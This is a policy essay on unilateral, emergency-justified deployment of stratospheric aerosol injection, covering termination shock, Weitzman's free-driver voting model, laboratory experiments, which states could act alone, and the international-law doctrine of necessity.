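# Governing Unilateral Deployment of Powerful Interventions Under Claimed Urgency

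## Acting alone in an emergency: what the question covers

Unilateral deployment means that one actor decides alone to put an intervention into use, without consulting the many people affected. The actor may be a government, company, laboratory or rich individual. Some actors defend this with an emergency claim, the assertion that harm is so near and grave that there is no time for normal consent or review. The claim needs the closest scrutiny when the action is hard to reverse, meaning that its effects are permanent or can be undone only slowly and at great expense.

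The question covers cases in which one actor decides, many others bear the effects, and the actor gives urgency as the reason for skipping their consent. All three conditions must hold. States that cool the planet together under a treaty are excluded because they have consulted one another, though they may still do it badly. A start-up that releases a trace of sulfur from a balloon is excluded because it affects almost nobody, even though it decides alone. A state that alters an enemy's weather as an act of war does not claim an emergency, and the 1977 ENMOD convention already bans such "hostile" environmental modification. Well-meant cooling has the least law governing it. That ban would not apply to cooling that aims to reduce climate harm, as the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a policy briefing from the UK's national academy of sciences, points out.

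The question covers a case whether or not the actor is sincere. The actor may be right about the emergency or honestly mistaken, and an outsider can rarely tell which from the claim alone.

### How solar geoengineering works

Most of the writing on this problem concerns solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, most often by putting particles into the stratosphere (stratospheric aerosol injection). Clouds, particles, air and the ground already reflect about 30% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth back into space, and the injections would raise that share slightly. In the version researchers have modelled most, aircraft or other carriers release sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, which begins about 8 km up at high latitudes and about 20 km in the tropics. Over roughly a month the gas turns into sulfate particles small enough to scatter sunlight efficiently,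 and winds spread them across a hemisphere within a few months.

Volcanoes provide the natural precedent. Mount Pinatubo put around 18 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991, and the global surface cooled for a few years, by about 0.3°C at the peak. The Royal Society estimates that a lasting 1°C of cooling would take 8 to 16 million tonnes every year. A single eruption cools less than a sustained programme of similar yearly size because the particles are gone before the oceans have fully responded. Five climate models given the same 20 million tonnes a year produced changes in the Earth's energy balance ranging from 0.8 to 2 watts per square metre, compared with about 2.3 watts in the other direction from the carbon dioxide added since pre-industrial times. A government that starts injecting therefore does not know, even to within a factor of two, how much cooling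 a given tonnage will produce.

The particles stay up for about a year, or up to two, depending on the height and latitude of release. In the lower atmosphere, rain would clear them in days or weeks. With an e-folding lifetime of one year, the fraction left after *t* years is e^(−t), so 98% remains after a week, 92% after a month, half after a little over eight months and less than 5% after three years. By contrast, about a fifth of any pulse of carbon dioxide is still in the air after a thousand years. Because the particles mask the effect of a gas that outlasts them by centuries, someone has to keep replacing them for as long as the cooling is wanted. Nobody could say at the start how long that would be, because it would depend on later emission cuts, how much carbon dioxide people remove from the air, and how sensitive the climate turns out to be.

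Masking is also incomplete, because the oceans would keep acidifying and global rainfall would fall more than if emission cuts had produced the same cooling. In model runs, injecting only near the equator or only in one hemisphere changes tropical rainfall greatly, whereas injecting at about 30° north and south together cools the planet more evenly. A coalition could do the latter more easily than one country working from its own airfields. Some regions could end up with worse changes in rainfall than without the injections, and researchers cannot yet tell from the models which ones.

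### Termination shock

Termination shock is the fast warming that would follow if large-scale solar geoengineering stopped suddenly and the warming it had masked returned. According to *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018), this would happen only if the cooling were large, ended abruptly, and did not resume for a substantial time.

They derive the threshold for "large" from the rate of warming that would count as a shock. No agreed figure exists, so they use 0.2°C per decade, about the peak rate in an optimistic emissions scenario. In climate models, roughly half of the full temperature response to a sudden change arrives within ten years. Suddenly stopping a programme that masks M degrees of warming would therefore add about M/2 degrees in the first decade, which stays at or below 0.2°C only if M is 0.4°C or less. If the programme masked a full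 degree, stopping it would add about half a degree in ten years. That equals the peak rate in the high-emissions scenario they use as their upper benchmark, and ordinary warming would come on top of it. The Royal Society also puts the point of concern at 0.4°C, and it expects strong effects on ecosystems that cannot adapt quickly.

A slow exit avoids the shock, but slow means slow. At 0.2°C per decade, winding down one degree of cooling takes fifty years.

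A short interruption does much less damage. Particles already in the stratosphere go on reflecting sunlight for months, and the oceans take time to warm, so Parker and Irvine estimate that operators would have some months to repair or replace the system before temperatures rose appreciably. On this basis, they argue that commentators have overstated the risk. An attacker would have to disable most of a fleet of hundreds of aircraft, probably spread over many airfields, and then keep anyone from rebuilding it in time.

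The argument is good, but it depends on two conditions: that someone maintains backup hardware, and that a few powerful countries run the programme by agreement. A government that acts alone lacks the agreement by definition and may well lack the backup. Parker and Irvine could answer that other capable states would have every reason to step in. If they did, they would be paying to maintain a programme they never chose. The 2018 paper has also not ended the dispute among scientists. In *‘Termination shock’*, a post to a geoengineering mailing list, Robock (2026) passed on a warning about the technology's planetary risks that Raymond Pierrehumbert, Julia Slingo, Michael Mann and Valérie Masson-Delmotte had published in the *Guardian*.

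The arithmetic implies that a lone deployment becomes harder to reverse as it grows. In the early years, while it masks about a tenth of a degree of warming, the actor can stop without a shock. Once it has offset about a decade of warming or more, stopping is itself dangerous. A government can therefore truthfully call its first injections provisional, even if the programme later grows too large for anyone to end safely.

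### Research, small trials and full deployment

The word "geoengineering" covers activities that differ in size by many orders of magnitude. Research, in the narrow sense, means computer modelling, laboratory work and the study of volcanoes, none of which releases any material. Small trials release grams or kilograms outdoors to learn how particles form and disperse or whether the equipment works. Full deployment would release millions of tonnes a year to change the climate.

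In 2022 a British balloon project called SATAN released 400 grams of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere. According to *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (Mathur, 2026), the US start-up Make Sunsets, which sells "cooling credits", reported releasing about 0.1 tonnes in all. Cooling the Earth by one degree would take, at the low end, 80 million times that amount every year. Nobody has yet attempted a release on that scale.

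The trials so far have had negligible environmental effects, but some have still met fierce opposition. SCoPEx, a Harvard project, planned to release a few kilograms of particles from a balloon platform. Its Swedish hosts called off a launch after Indigenous communities objected, and the team abandoned the project in March 2024. A few kilograms could not have harmed the objectors' climate, so such disputes must be about something else, such as who gets a say and what the trial might lead to. Those are fair questions to put to researchers, but unilateral deployment raises a different question because its physical effects fall on people who had no say.

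Trials become harder to distinguish from deployment as they grow. Researchers can use small trials to study particles and nozzles. But the Royal Society cites an estimate that a three-month experiment in the tropics would need to affect the Earth's energy balance three times as much as the Pinatubo eruption did before satellites could detect the effect with confidence. Anyone who proposes a test big enough to measure the planet's response is proposing deployment.

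### Why this technology dominates the debate

Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* notes that stratospheric injection could be relatively quick and cheap to deploy. That alone makes a lone actor easier to imagine here than in most fields. How easily one could act in practice is open to dispute. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

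The technology is also associated with emergencies because it could act quickly. Emission cuts and carbon removal take decades to show in the temperature record, but injection could start to lower global average temperatures within months, according to Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection on the geopolitics of the subject. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, observed in 2025 that people typically describe geoengineering as an emergency measure that allows more time for emission cuts. Its speed and this common description already give any government part of an argument for acting without consent.

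No binding international agreement specifically governs research on solar geoengineering or its deployment. People who disagree sharply about the science tend to agree that this is a problem. David Keith, a geophysicist at the University of Chicago, told a New York panel in September 2026 that a quarter-century of research had found no "showstoppers", but he acknowledged "legitimate concerns about governance". Frontiers, which organised the event, reported his remarks in *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026). According to Mathur, the UN Environment Programme holds that current evidence does not support the technology as a viable response to climate change, and lists the lack of a global governance framework among its reasons. The legal scholars Edward Parson and Jesse Reynolds, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, call the strongest concerns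 "social and political" rather than technical.

Policy bodies have begun to plan for this possibility. The European Union has opened a €35 million tender for work on detecting such interventions, partly because it is concerned that a government or company might deploy one without international agreement. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) describes four scenarios set in 2036 in which policymakers may have to decide about aerosol injection.

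The other main fields are gene editing, pathogen research and artificial intelligence. An engineered organism, once released, can pass its new trait to wild relatives across a border. A laboratory that makes a virus more transmissible to prepare for a pandemic exposes people far away if the virus escapes. An AI developer can deploy a powerful system worldwide on its own judgement and argue that a less careful rival would otherwise do so first. Each field has a standing reason for haste, whether a disease that is killing people now, the next outbreak or a competitor. None of them has a measure as convenient as the known lifetime of particles in the stratosphere, which is one reason to work through the problem for the stratosphere before considering the other fields.

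### The heatwave case

In a hypothetical case, a heatwave kills thousands of people in a hot, populous country. Its government announces that it will begin aerosol injection in six months without waiting for a treaty.

The government has a serious argument for acting alone. Its people are dying, and it has little reason to wait for diplomacy, since states at the UN Environment Assembly failed in both 2019 and 2024 to agree even on an assessment of the technology. But the particles will spread beyond its territory and may disrupt another country's monsoon.

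It will not soon be clear who was right, either. The Royal Society reproduces four simulations of temperatures in Beijing with the same greenhouse gases and the same injections, differing only in the climate's natural variability. Over the ten years after injection begins, temperatures appear to recover in one run, stabilise in another, and continue or resume rising in the other two. A government could therefore claim success when it had only been lucky, and a neighbour could blame the injections for a drought that would have happened anyway.

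Judging the announcement raises several questions. Could this government act alone, and would it then be the free driver, the actor who wants the most of a cheap intervention and so sets its level for everyone? Is there really no time to consult others? How much should the government distrust its own confidence, given that many governments could make this choice and the most optimistic one will move first (the unilateralist's curse)? Would the emergency option lead countries to do less to cut emissions, a form of moral hazard? The next questions are about rules: when to authorise emergency use, how to design a moratorium that holds, and how to respond once someone has already gone ahead. Before anyone can say which rules this reasoning supports, it must also be tested on an AI developer that cites urgency, a government that cites urgency over AI, and plans to stop rivals by force or by a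 single decisive act.

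## Work out who could act alone

An emergency claim endangers other people only if the actor can carry out the intervention without their help. The usual argument that many actors could carry out aerosol injection alone starts with its price.

### The price of cooling the planet

In 2008 the economist Scott Barrett called the economics of geoengineering "incredible" because reflecting sunlight would cost so little compared with cutting emissions. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) gives a rough figure of $8 billion a year for offsetting the warming projected for this century, taken from a 2012 study by McClellan and colleagues. *Unpacking Solar Geoengineering Governance Challenges* (Rotiroti, 2024), a master's thesis reviewing the field, cites Klepper and Rickels for a figure as low as $1 billion and puts the cost of cutting emissions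 at 1 to 7% of world output. One per cent of world output is about a trillion dollars, so even $8 billion a year is less than a hundredth of the lowest estimate for cutting emissions.

Weitzman concluded that any determined country with even a medium-sized economy could cool the planet by itself, "if unopposed". The political scientist David Victor imagined a "Greenfinger", a rich person who decides to fix the climate alone, and the World Economic Forum's *Are we at risk from rogue geoengineering?* (2013) raised the fear that a rogue state or individual might hijack the technology. But Greenfinger would have to keep paying, and fifty years of cooling at $8 billion a year would cost $400 billion, enough to exhaust all but the largest fortunes.

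The $8 billion is also only the direct cost of getting the particles up. An actor defying other countries would have to guard its airfields and keep spare aircraft, and it might face claims for compensation. No one can yet buy the right aircraft, either. At a 2023 conference reported by Rotiroti, climate scientist Lili Xia said that no existing design can efficiently release the material at the best height, between 20 and 25 km. Daniele Visioni, another climate scientist there, compared the fleet a global programme would need to that of FedEx, and its yearly flights to the departures from New York's JFK airport. The low estimates are therefore for running a fleet that someone must first develop.

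### The free-driver model

The familiar problem in climate policy is the free rider, which benefits from other countries' emission cuts without paying for any. Weitzman's free driver causes the opposite problem by deploying as much of a cheap intervention as it wants for itself, so the whole world gets that amount.

In a hypothetical group of three countries with equal populations, the cool country wants 0.2°C of cooling, the temperate one 0.6°C and the hot one 1.0°C. Each can inject at no cost, and none can undo what another has done. If the cool country injects enough for 0.2°C, the temperate country adds 0.4°C, and the hot country then adds another 0.4°C. The process stops at 1.0°C because no country wants more. In Weitzman's notation, the outcome is ỹ = max{x₁, …, xₙ}, where xᵢ is the level that country *i* prefers. The hot country gets what it wanted, while the temperate country gets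 0.4°C more cooling than it wanted and the cool country 0.8°C more.

To measure the damage, Weitzman charges each country λ for every unit of cooling above its preferred level and 1 − λ for every unit below it. He sets λ at 3/4, "somewhat arbitrarily", which makes too much cooling three times as bad as too little. In the example the losses are:

| Cooling | Cool country | Temperate country | Hot country | Total loss |
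|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.2°C | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.6°C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1.0°C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.90 |

Here the free driver leaves the three countries worse off in total than if nobody had injected anything. If they had instead wanted 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0°C of cooling, the hot country's choice would have been far better than no cooling. A low price lets one country decide for everyone, but the harm this does depends on how far the countries disagree.

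Weitzman's remedy is a world assembly in which each country's vote counts in proportion to its population. Raising the level of cooling takes three-quarters of the votes, and lowering it takes one-quarter. In the example, all three countries vote to go from zero to 0.2°C. A motion to go to 0.6°C wins only two-thirds and fails, so the assembly stops at the level with the smallest total loss. Weitzman proves that the assembly generally stops at that level when the required majority equals λ. With λ at one-half, his rule becomes ordinary majority voting. Under the three-quarters rule, even India, with a little under a fifth of the world's population, would need allies representing well over half of the world's population to raise the level of cooling.

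The scheme has one advantage over a treaty on emissions: governments have no large bill to divide. But the proof works only if every country weighs too much cooling against too little in the same way, and Weitzman concedes that he has no strong foundation for assuming this. A government whose people are dying of heat is the most likely to claim an emergency, and it would probably consider too little cooling the worse error, so the three-quarters rule may be wrong for it.

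It would also be hard to get the hot country to join, since it is the only one that does better without the assembly. Weitzman answers "Almost surely yes" when asked whether his proposal is naive, and notes that few international votes are binding. The rule would also need to limit how fast a programme can change. Otherwise, a quarter of the votes could shut down a large programme overnight and cause a termination shock.

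### What players did in a laboratory

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested whether people behave as free drivers. They recruited 144 students at Bologna University and put them in teams of two, partly because national decisions are also made collectively. In the main part, each group of six teams represented a small world and played 15 rounds. The experimenters never mentioned the climate, and teams chose only how much to "produce".

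Two of the six teams did best if the group's total was 2 units, two if it was 6, and two if it was 10. In every round, a team received 150 tokens, could produce up to 15 units at 4 tokens each, and lost 10 tokens for each unit by which the total was above or below its ideal. Its earnings were 150 − 4*g* − 10|*G* − *G*\*|, where *g* is the team's own production, *G* is the group's total and *G*\* is the team's ideal total. A team that wanted a higher total could therefore spend 4 tokens on another unit to save 10, regardless of how this affected the other teams.

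A total of 6 would have maximised the group's earnings. Groups averaged 9.8, nearly two-thirds more, and earned 82% of what they could have. The teams with the highest ideal did 86% of the producing and ended up with about 65% more than the teams with the lowest.

The payoffs made overproduction the selfish choice, so the fact that it happened is not very informative. The experiment also found that fairness and repeated dealings did almost nothing to restrain it. However, teams could not talk to one another, make a treaty or threaten force, and Abatayo and colleagues expect communication to help. Every team was also given the means to act, so the result bears on what capable actors would do but not on how many there are.

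### Whether a lone deployer could keep going

Horton (2011) argues in *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism* that hardly any states could act alone, because international politics is more likely to push them towards cooperation. In an earlier mailing-list post, Horton explained that a deployer controls only its own injections. The climate it gets also depends on what other states inject, how fast the world cuts emissions and, above all, whether anyone deploys countermeasures.

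The problem gets worse over time for a lone actor, because it must keep replacing the particles for decades while opponents can use sanctions, sabotage or force whenever they choose. Greenfinger looks especially weak, since he has no air force and the government of the country where he lives can arrest him.

Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, found that an uninterrupted programme to lower global temperature by 1°C by mid-century would take a hundred or more specialised aircraft. According to the Salata Institute's announcement of the study, *New paper* (2025), only the United States and China could do this over other nations' objections. Horton and colleagues think the extent to which those two countries agree would strongly influence whether such a programme happens and how disruptive it is. Even powerful countries face significant constraints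 that weaken the incentive to act alone, according to SRM360's guide *Unilateral deployment*. The Salata Institute's 2026 finding on rogue players is consistent with this.

A role-playing exercise that Edward Parson and Jesse Reynolds describe in *What if someone just does it?* (2019) offers some support. About sixty people from sixteen countries, in eight teams, advised governments and other powerful decision-makers on how to respond to unauthorised deployment. The organisers struggled to invent a scenario in which a private or grassroots effort had a noticeable and lasting effect on the climate. When states acted, they expected the dispute to play out over several years of moves and negotiation. All eight teams tried to bring the programme under shared control and none tried to shut it down, although many participants had arrived sceptical or strongly opposed. Parson and Reynolds admit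 that this may be an artefact of the exercise. The participants, at a summer school in Banff, were under much less pressure than a cabinet would be just after its country's monsoon failed.

Others think the list of capable actors is longer. *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance* (Martin and Moore, 2025) argues that many states and even some non-state actors could afford aerosol injection, that existing law would restrain them only weakly, and that worsening heat will make acting alone more attractive. McLaren's 2024 essay *It's Not the Climate, Stupid* reports that the political scientist Florian Rabitz examined access to technology, suitable territory and the power to resist sanctions or military pressure, and concluded that several major powers might be able to sustain a deployment. That would extend the list beyond two, but only to other major powers.

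Much of this disagreement is about the size of the programme. The two-country finding concerns a full degree of cooling. If the fleet shrinks roughly in line with the cooling, a tenth of a degree would take about ten aircraft, which many more governments could manage. They might have reason to, since McLaren points out that states could inject for prestige, for bargaining power or to justify selling more oil, none of which requires controlling the world's temperature. Parson and Reynolds likewise expect the first steps of a deployment to aim more at political effects than environmental ones. Many more actors could therefore start a programme than could achieve a full degree of cooling, and a small start may be enough to set off a crisis.

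### Counter-geoengineering: deterrent or escalation?

Weitzman's model depends on his assumption that nobody can reverse the cooling. If anyone could reverse it freely, he writes, the result would be "anarchy with an undefined outcome" instead of rule by the most extreme preference. Using technical methods to cancel someone else's cooling is called counter-geoengineering. A country might release particles that absorb sunlight, or fluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. McLaren also uses the term for physically halting the injections.

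Economists writing for the London School of Economics modelled countries that first decide whether to join a treaty. Those that join either abstain or intervene together, and without a treaty each country acts for itself. When countries could warm the planet as well as cool it, the result was either an arms race or abstention, depending on how closely they agreed about the best temperature. The threat of warming is therefore least reliable as a deterrent when preferences are far apart, which is also when free driving does the most harm.

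The Bologna students also played a version of this. In half the sessions, teams could produce negative units that cancelled other teams' production. The total in these sessions averaged 5.97, close to the optimum of 6, but it varied widely. It was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds, zero or below in about 23%, which means no cooling or outright warming, and 15 or above in about 16%. Groups earned 34% of the possible maximum, compared with 82% when no team could cancel another's production.

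Abatayo and colleagues had predicted heavy losses from a war of effort, with each side cancelling the other's work. The war was milder than predicted and caused losses of 22% of the maximum, compared with 44% from the swings. The experimenters think that teams held back to avoid escalation and so became hard to predict, which left everyone else guessing how much to produce. Losses from the swings fell as players gained experience, but never disappeared. Governments would have fewer chances to practise, and in a real climate, unlike in the game, one year's mistakes would carry over into the next.

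The threat of counter-geoengineering may well discourage some lone deployments. Scholars whom McLaren cites think so, though at the risk of "dangerous brinkmanship". It is still a poor safeguard, because a threat deters only if the other side believes it, and nobody has built the means to carry this one out. A neighbour that can impose sanctions or has an air force can make more believable threats.

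### A checklist, applied to the heatwave

To judge whether an actor could act alone, it helps to consider separately what the programme would cost, how long it must run, whether others would see it, whose cooperation it needs and who could stop it. The assessment below covers these points for the government that promised to start injecting within six months of a deadly heatwave.

| What to ask | The heatwave government |
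|---|---|
| Cost: can it pay for everything, including the fleet and its protection? | Probably. A populous country can find a few billion dollars a year, but it still has to develop the aircraft. |
| Duration: can it keep going for as long as the cooling must last? | Doubtful. Later governments would have to maintain the programme for decades, whatever sanctions they faced. |
| Visibility: would others notice in time to respond? | Yes, because it has announced the plan. It could not have hidden a full-scale fleet anyway. |
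| Dependence: whose cooperation does it need? | It needs other states not to counteract the cooling, and probably foreign airfields if it wants to inject evenly on both sides of the equator. |
| Stopping: who could make it stop? | The United States or China, and perhaps a strong neighbour. |

Visibility is the factor most likely to change with the size of the programme. Outsiders could miss a small, unannounced release. In 2023 the White House urged the US government to prepare for deployment by other public or private actors and to develop tools for detecting it, according to The New Republic's *White House Floats the Idea of Blocking Out the Sun*.

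On these answers, the government could start flights but probably could not set the world's temperature. No country could design and build a hundred specialised aircraft in six months, so the government's first flights would be a political act with little effect on the heat. Its neighbours have time to bargain, and they should do so before the programme grows too large to stop safely. But if Washington or Beijing supplied and protected the aircraft, the government could become a free driver in Weitzman's sense, and its neighbours would have to live with the temperature it chose.

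## Test the claim that there is no time

The heatwave government argues that it can't wait for a treaty, which would take years, because its people are dying now. Governments have often broken agreements and claimed they had no choice, so international law already has a test for such claims. Lawyers developed it in disputes over debts, ships and rivers, but it is still the most fully worked-out way to judge a claim of emergency.

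### The legal excuse of necessity

A state can plead necessity to excuse conduct that it concedes would otherwise break an international obligation. Article 25 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, sets the conditions. The act must be the only way for the state to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril". It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation was owed, or of the international community as a whole. A state that meets these conditions still cannot use the plea if the obligation rules it out or if the state contributed to the emergency.

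A plea fails the "only way" condition if the state had another lawful option, even a costlier or less convenient one. Working with other states or through an international organisation counts as an option, so a government that acts alone has to show why that would not have worked. The excuse lasts only as long as the peril, and the state may still have to compensate those it harmed. Force against another state falls under separate rules, including those on self-defence.

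In the doctoral thesis *Necessity in International Law*, Manton (2016) describes the necessity defence as covering only a breach of an obligation owed to a "less imperilled" state. Aerosol injection could easily fail that test, because a country facing deadly heat may not be in greater danger than a neighbour that would lose its monsoon.

The wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* is an example of a convincing emergency. In March 1967 the tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and its oil threatened the coast. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. The government's only legal justification was the extreme danger and the failure of those remedies, and no state protested. Anyone could see the oil, and the bombing was over in days. In August 1914, by contrast, Germany's chancellor invoked necessity to defend the invasion of Belgium and Luxembourg,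 telling parliament that necessity knows no law.

### How Hungary's plea failed

The International Court of Justice applied the conditions in 1997 to a dispute over dams on the Danube. Under a 1977 treaty, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build a joint system of locks and power stations at Gabčíkovo in Slovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and later abandoned its share of the project. It argued that the dams would destroy wetlands and spoil the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

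The court readily accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in its environment. It rejected the rest of the plea without deciding which side had the better science. Hungary had pointed to serious uncertainties about the project, but the court held that a state must establish a peril and that fearing one is not enough. The peril also had to be imminent, meaning close at hand. A distant harm could qualify if it was already certain and inevitable, but the harms Hungary feared depended on slow natural processes and on operating rules the two governments had not yet settled. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had itself reported in June 1989 that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were complete.

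Hungary also had other options. It could have regularly tipped gravel into the river below Nagymaros to make up for erosion, and treated Budapest's water, at greater expense. Negotiations that might have changed the project and extended its deadlines were still under way. The court also held that Hungary had helped to bring about any emergency that existed. It had signed the treaty after many studies, asked in 1983 to slow the work down, asked in 1989 to speed it up, and stopped work three months later.

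Czechoslovakia responded with its own unilateral act in October 1992, when it dammed the Danube on its territory and diverted 80 to 90% of the water into the canal for the Gabčíkovo power station. It too claimed to have had no choice, arguing that Hungary's breach had made the diversion inevitable.

The ruling is not a general precedent for caution. Hungary was stopping a risky project, whereas a government that injects aerosols would be starting one, and the court protected the two states' agreement. It also ruled eight years after Hungary stopped work, too late to restrain anyone. The conditions would be more useful if governments applied them before acting. The judges declined to settle the science, so a neighbour can reject an emergency claim on the ground that alternatives existed, without first winning an argument about climate models.

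The law is less suited to a small chance of an enormous loss. It allows for some uncertainty if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. But a one-in-five chance of catastrophe would probably fail that test, although few people would think it sensible to ignore such a risk.

### The heatwave government's plea

The heatwave government would need the excuse only if its injections broke an obligation. The most likely one is a state's general duty, which the court restated, to ensure that activities under its control respect the environment of other states.

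The government could easily show an essential interest. The peril is grave, and further warming is much more certain than the damage Hungary predicted, so a court might accept the peril as imminent even if the worst is decades away. The plea would probably fail on the "only way" condition, because the government could open cooling centres, change working hours and strengthen its power grid, and each of these would save lives sooner than aircraft that nobody has built. The government would also struggle to show that its injections would not seriously harm its neighbours.

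The rule that bars states from pleading necessity if they contributed to the emergency would affect countries very unequally. The contribution has to be substantial, so a hot, poor country with low emissions could probably still make the plea. A court might well refuse it to the United States or China, the world's two largest emitters and the countries best able to deploy over other nations' objections.

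### Who declares a climate emergency

Climate researchers have raised similar doubts. Horton (2015), in *The Emergency Framing of Solar Geoengineering*, defines an emergency by three parts: a high risk of serious loss, a sense that the response must be rapid, and a feeling that the response is essential to avoiding the loss. Each part involves a judgement about how much loss is serious or how soon is urgent, and climate scientists have no agreed definition of a climate emergency that would settle these questions.

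Sillmann, Lenton and colleagues (2015), in *Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate*, argue that people declare emergencies rather than discover them. A declaration can serve political ends, and it suspends ordinary decision-making just when someone proposes to alter the planet's climate. Handing the decision to scientists would avoid some of these problems, but as Horton notes, critics object that it would put experts in charge of a choice that belongs to the public.

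This argument goes too far if it means that facts hardly matter. The oil off Cornwall was real, and so are deaths in a heatwave. But counting deaths does not settle how many would justify changing another country's weather. The actor that wants to deploy is the worst placed to set that threshold, and under international law a state is already not the sole judge of whether necessity justifies its actions.

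The actor may not be the one in greatest danger. *Considering stratospheric aerosol injections beyond an environmental frame* argues that there is good reason to expect interest in these injections from actors that are not necessarily suffering the most immediate or severe effects of climate change. An outsider should therefore check who faces the emergency and whether those people have asked for this remedy.

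### Whether anyone could see it coming

The most commonly proposed emergency is a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a small further change triggers feedbacks that shift part of the climate system into a different state. Crossing one could cause an ice sheet to collapse or the Amazon rainforest to die back. Heyward and Rayner trace the concept's use in climate debate to descriptions of social change.

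To act just in time, a government would need a warning that is both early and precise. Sillmann and colleagues explain why it is unlikely to get one. The known warning signs do not give a date, and they work only if the pressure on a system grows slowly compared with the system's own pace of change. Warming is now fast compared with how quickly ice sheets, ocean circulation and large forests change, so these systems may give no reliable signal. They also respond with a delay, so an ice sheet may already have lost its stability by the time anyone notices. Evidence available in 2015 suggested that ocean warming had pushed the West Antarctic ice sheet past its tipping point within the previous twenty years, and nobody had declared an emergency.

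Markusson, Ginn and colleagues (2014), in *'In case of emergency press here'*, started from the legal doctrine of necessity and met the same obstacle. A government has to specify the peril reliably, but scientists cannot yet predict abrupt climate change well enough for it to do so. Reaching scientific agreement and then political acceptance uses up much of any warning time, which makes it tempting to justify acting before anyone has established the peril.

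### Whether the remedy would work in time

Aerosols can start to cool the air within months, but some of the feared emergencies have little to do with air temperature. According to *Climate engineering reconsidered* (Barrett, Lenton and colleagues, 2014), warm ocean water would presumably cause any breakup of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and reversing the process would take centuries. Reflecting sunlight also provides little direct cooling during the polar winter, when there is hardly any sunlight.

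Futerman, Adhikari and colleagues (2023), in *The interaction of Solar Radiation Modification with Earth System Tipping Elements*, later reviewed the evidence system by system. They assumed a programme that starts before the thresholds and holds global temperature steady while people cut emissions and remove carbon dioxide. Then they considered whether cooling could reverse a change already under way. Some of their assessments are:

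| System | Steady cooling, begun early | Reversal once under way | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | Offsets the causes partly or fully | Likely ineffective | Intermediate |
| Antarctic ice sheet | Unknown | Likely ineffective | Weak |
| Mountain glaciers | Offsets the causes partly or fully | Likely partially effective | Intermediate |
| Winter Arctic sea ice | Offsets the causes partly | Likely effective with enough local cooling | Intermediate |

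An early, well-run cooling programme could at least partly reduce the risk of tipping in most of the systems studied, though the uncertainties are very large. Emergency use looks much less promising, because nobody can predict precisely when tipping will begin. Cooling would therefore do the most good before most people would call the situation an emergency.

A supporter could answer that the emergency has already begun and that rising emissions alone justify injection. Sillmann and colleagues considered this argument and objected that the world would be taking an unprecedented risk without knowing which disasters it was preventing or causing. The later review makes the physical case for early cooling stronger than it looked in 2015. But it doesn't justify skipping consultation, because a programme that starts gently and runs for decades leaves time to ask other countries first.

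Regional disasters produce a different mismatch. Barrett and colleagues thought injection might be effective against a disrupted monsoon, but judged it politically unlikely because countries expecting harm would retaliate. Sillmann and colleagues doubted that it would even be effective. Aerosols act over a much larger area than one monsoon and change rainfall unevenly, so they might add to the threat. Timothy Lenton, a climate scientist who works on tipping points, co-wrote both papers, which suggests how unsettled the question was.

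The same problem applies to heatwaves. Injection might not reduce extreme weather in the place that had the heatwave, and Sillmann and colleagues argue that no single event justifies declaring a global emergency.

### Why refusing to plan is also dangerous

Horton concluded that researchers should drop the emergency framing, but he thought the technology might have better uses. One was "peak shaving", in which operators gradually add a modest amount of cooling to moderate the warmest decades and withdraw it as emissions fall.

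Markusson and colleagues shared many of his worries but drew a different conclusion. They expected emergency arguments to persist and warned that ignoring or repressing them would be dangerous. They were right that the arguments would persist, since the Carnegie Endowment still found the emergency description typical in 2025. The danger is that if no one has discussed in advance what would count as an emergency, a frightened cabinet will decide in a few days, probably with advice from whoever already has the equipment.

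Horton's questions would make a good start on a plan. Has anyone shown that the method works, and what are its risks? Could people adapt instead? Has the system already crossed its threshold, and if so, can cooling bring it back? If it has not, would there be a detectable warning? Officials can work through these questions before an emergency and publish what evidence they would accept. They can do this without ordering aircraft, which partly answers the worry that planning for an emergency makes the emergency option more attractive.

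### Rotblat and the German bomb

An emergency claim can be reasonable at first and stop being true while the work goes on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the Allied programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He believed that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. His fear was reasonable because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany began a weapons programme the following year.

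By 1942, however, the German army had decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up any attempt to build one on an industrial scale. The Allies did not know this. When Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, he left Los Alamos. He was the only scientist to leave the project for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place in July.

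The scientists had reason to start in 1941, because on what they knew then, being second could have meant losing the war to Hitler. The war against Japan later gave the project another purpose, but that was a different argument and needed a fresh decision about whether the bomb was still necessary. Instead, a large organisation kept working towards the bomb after its original reason for building it had gone.

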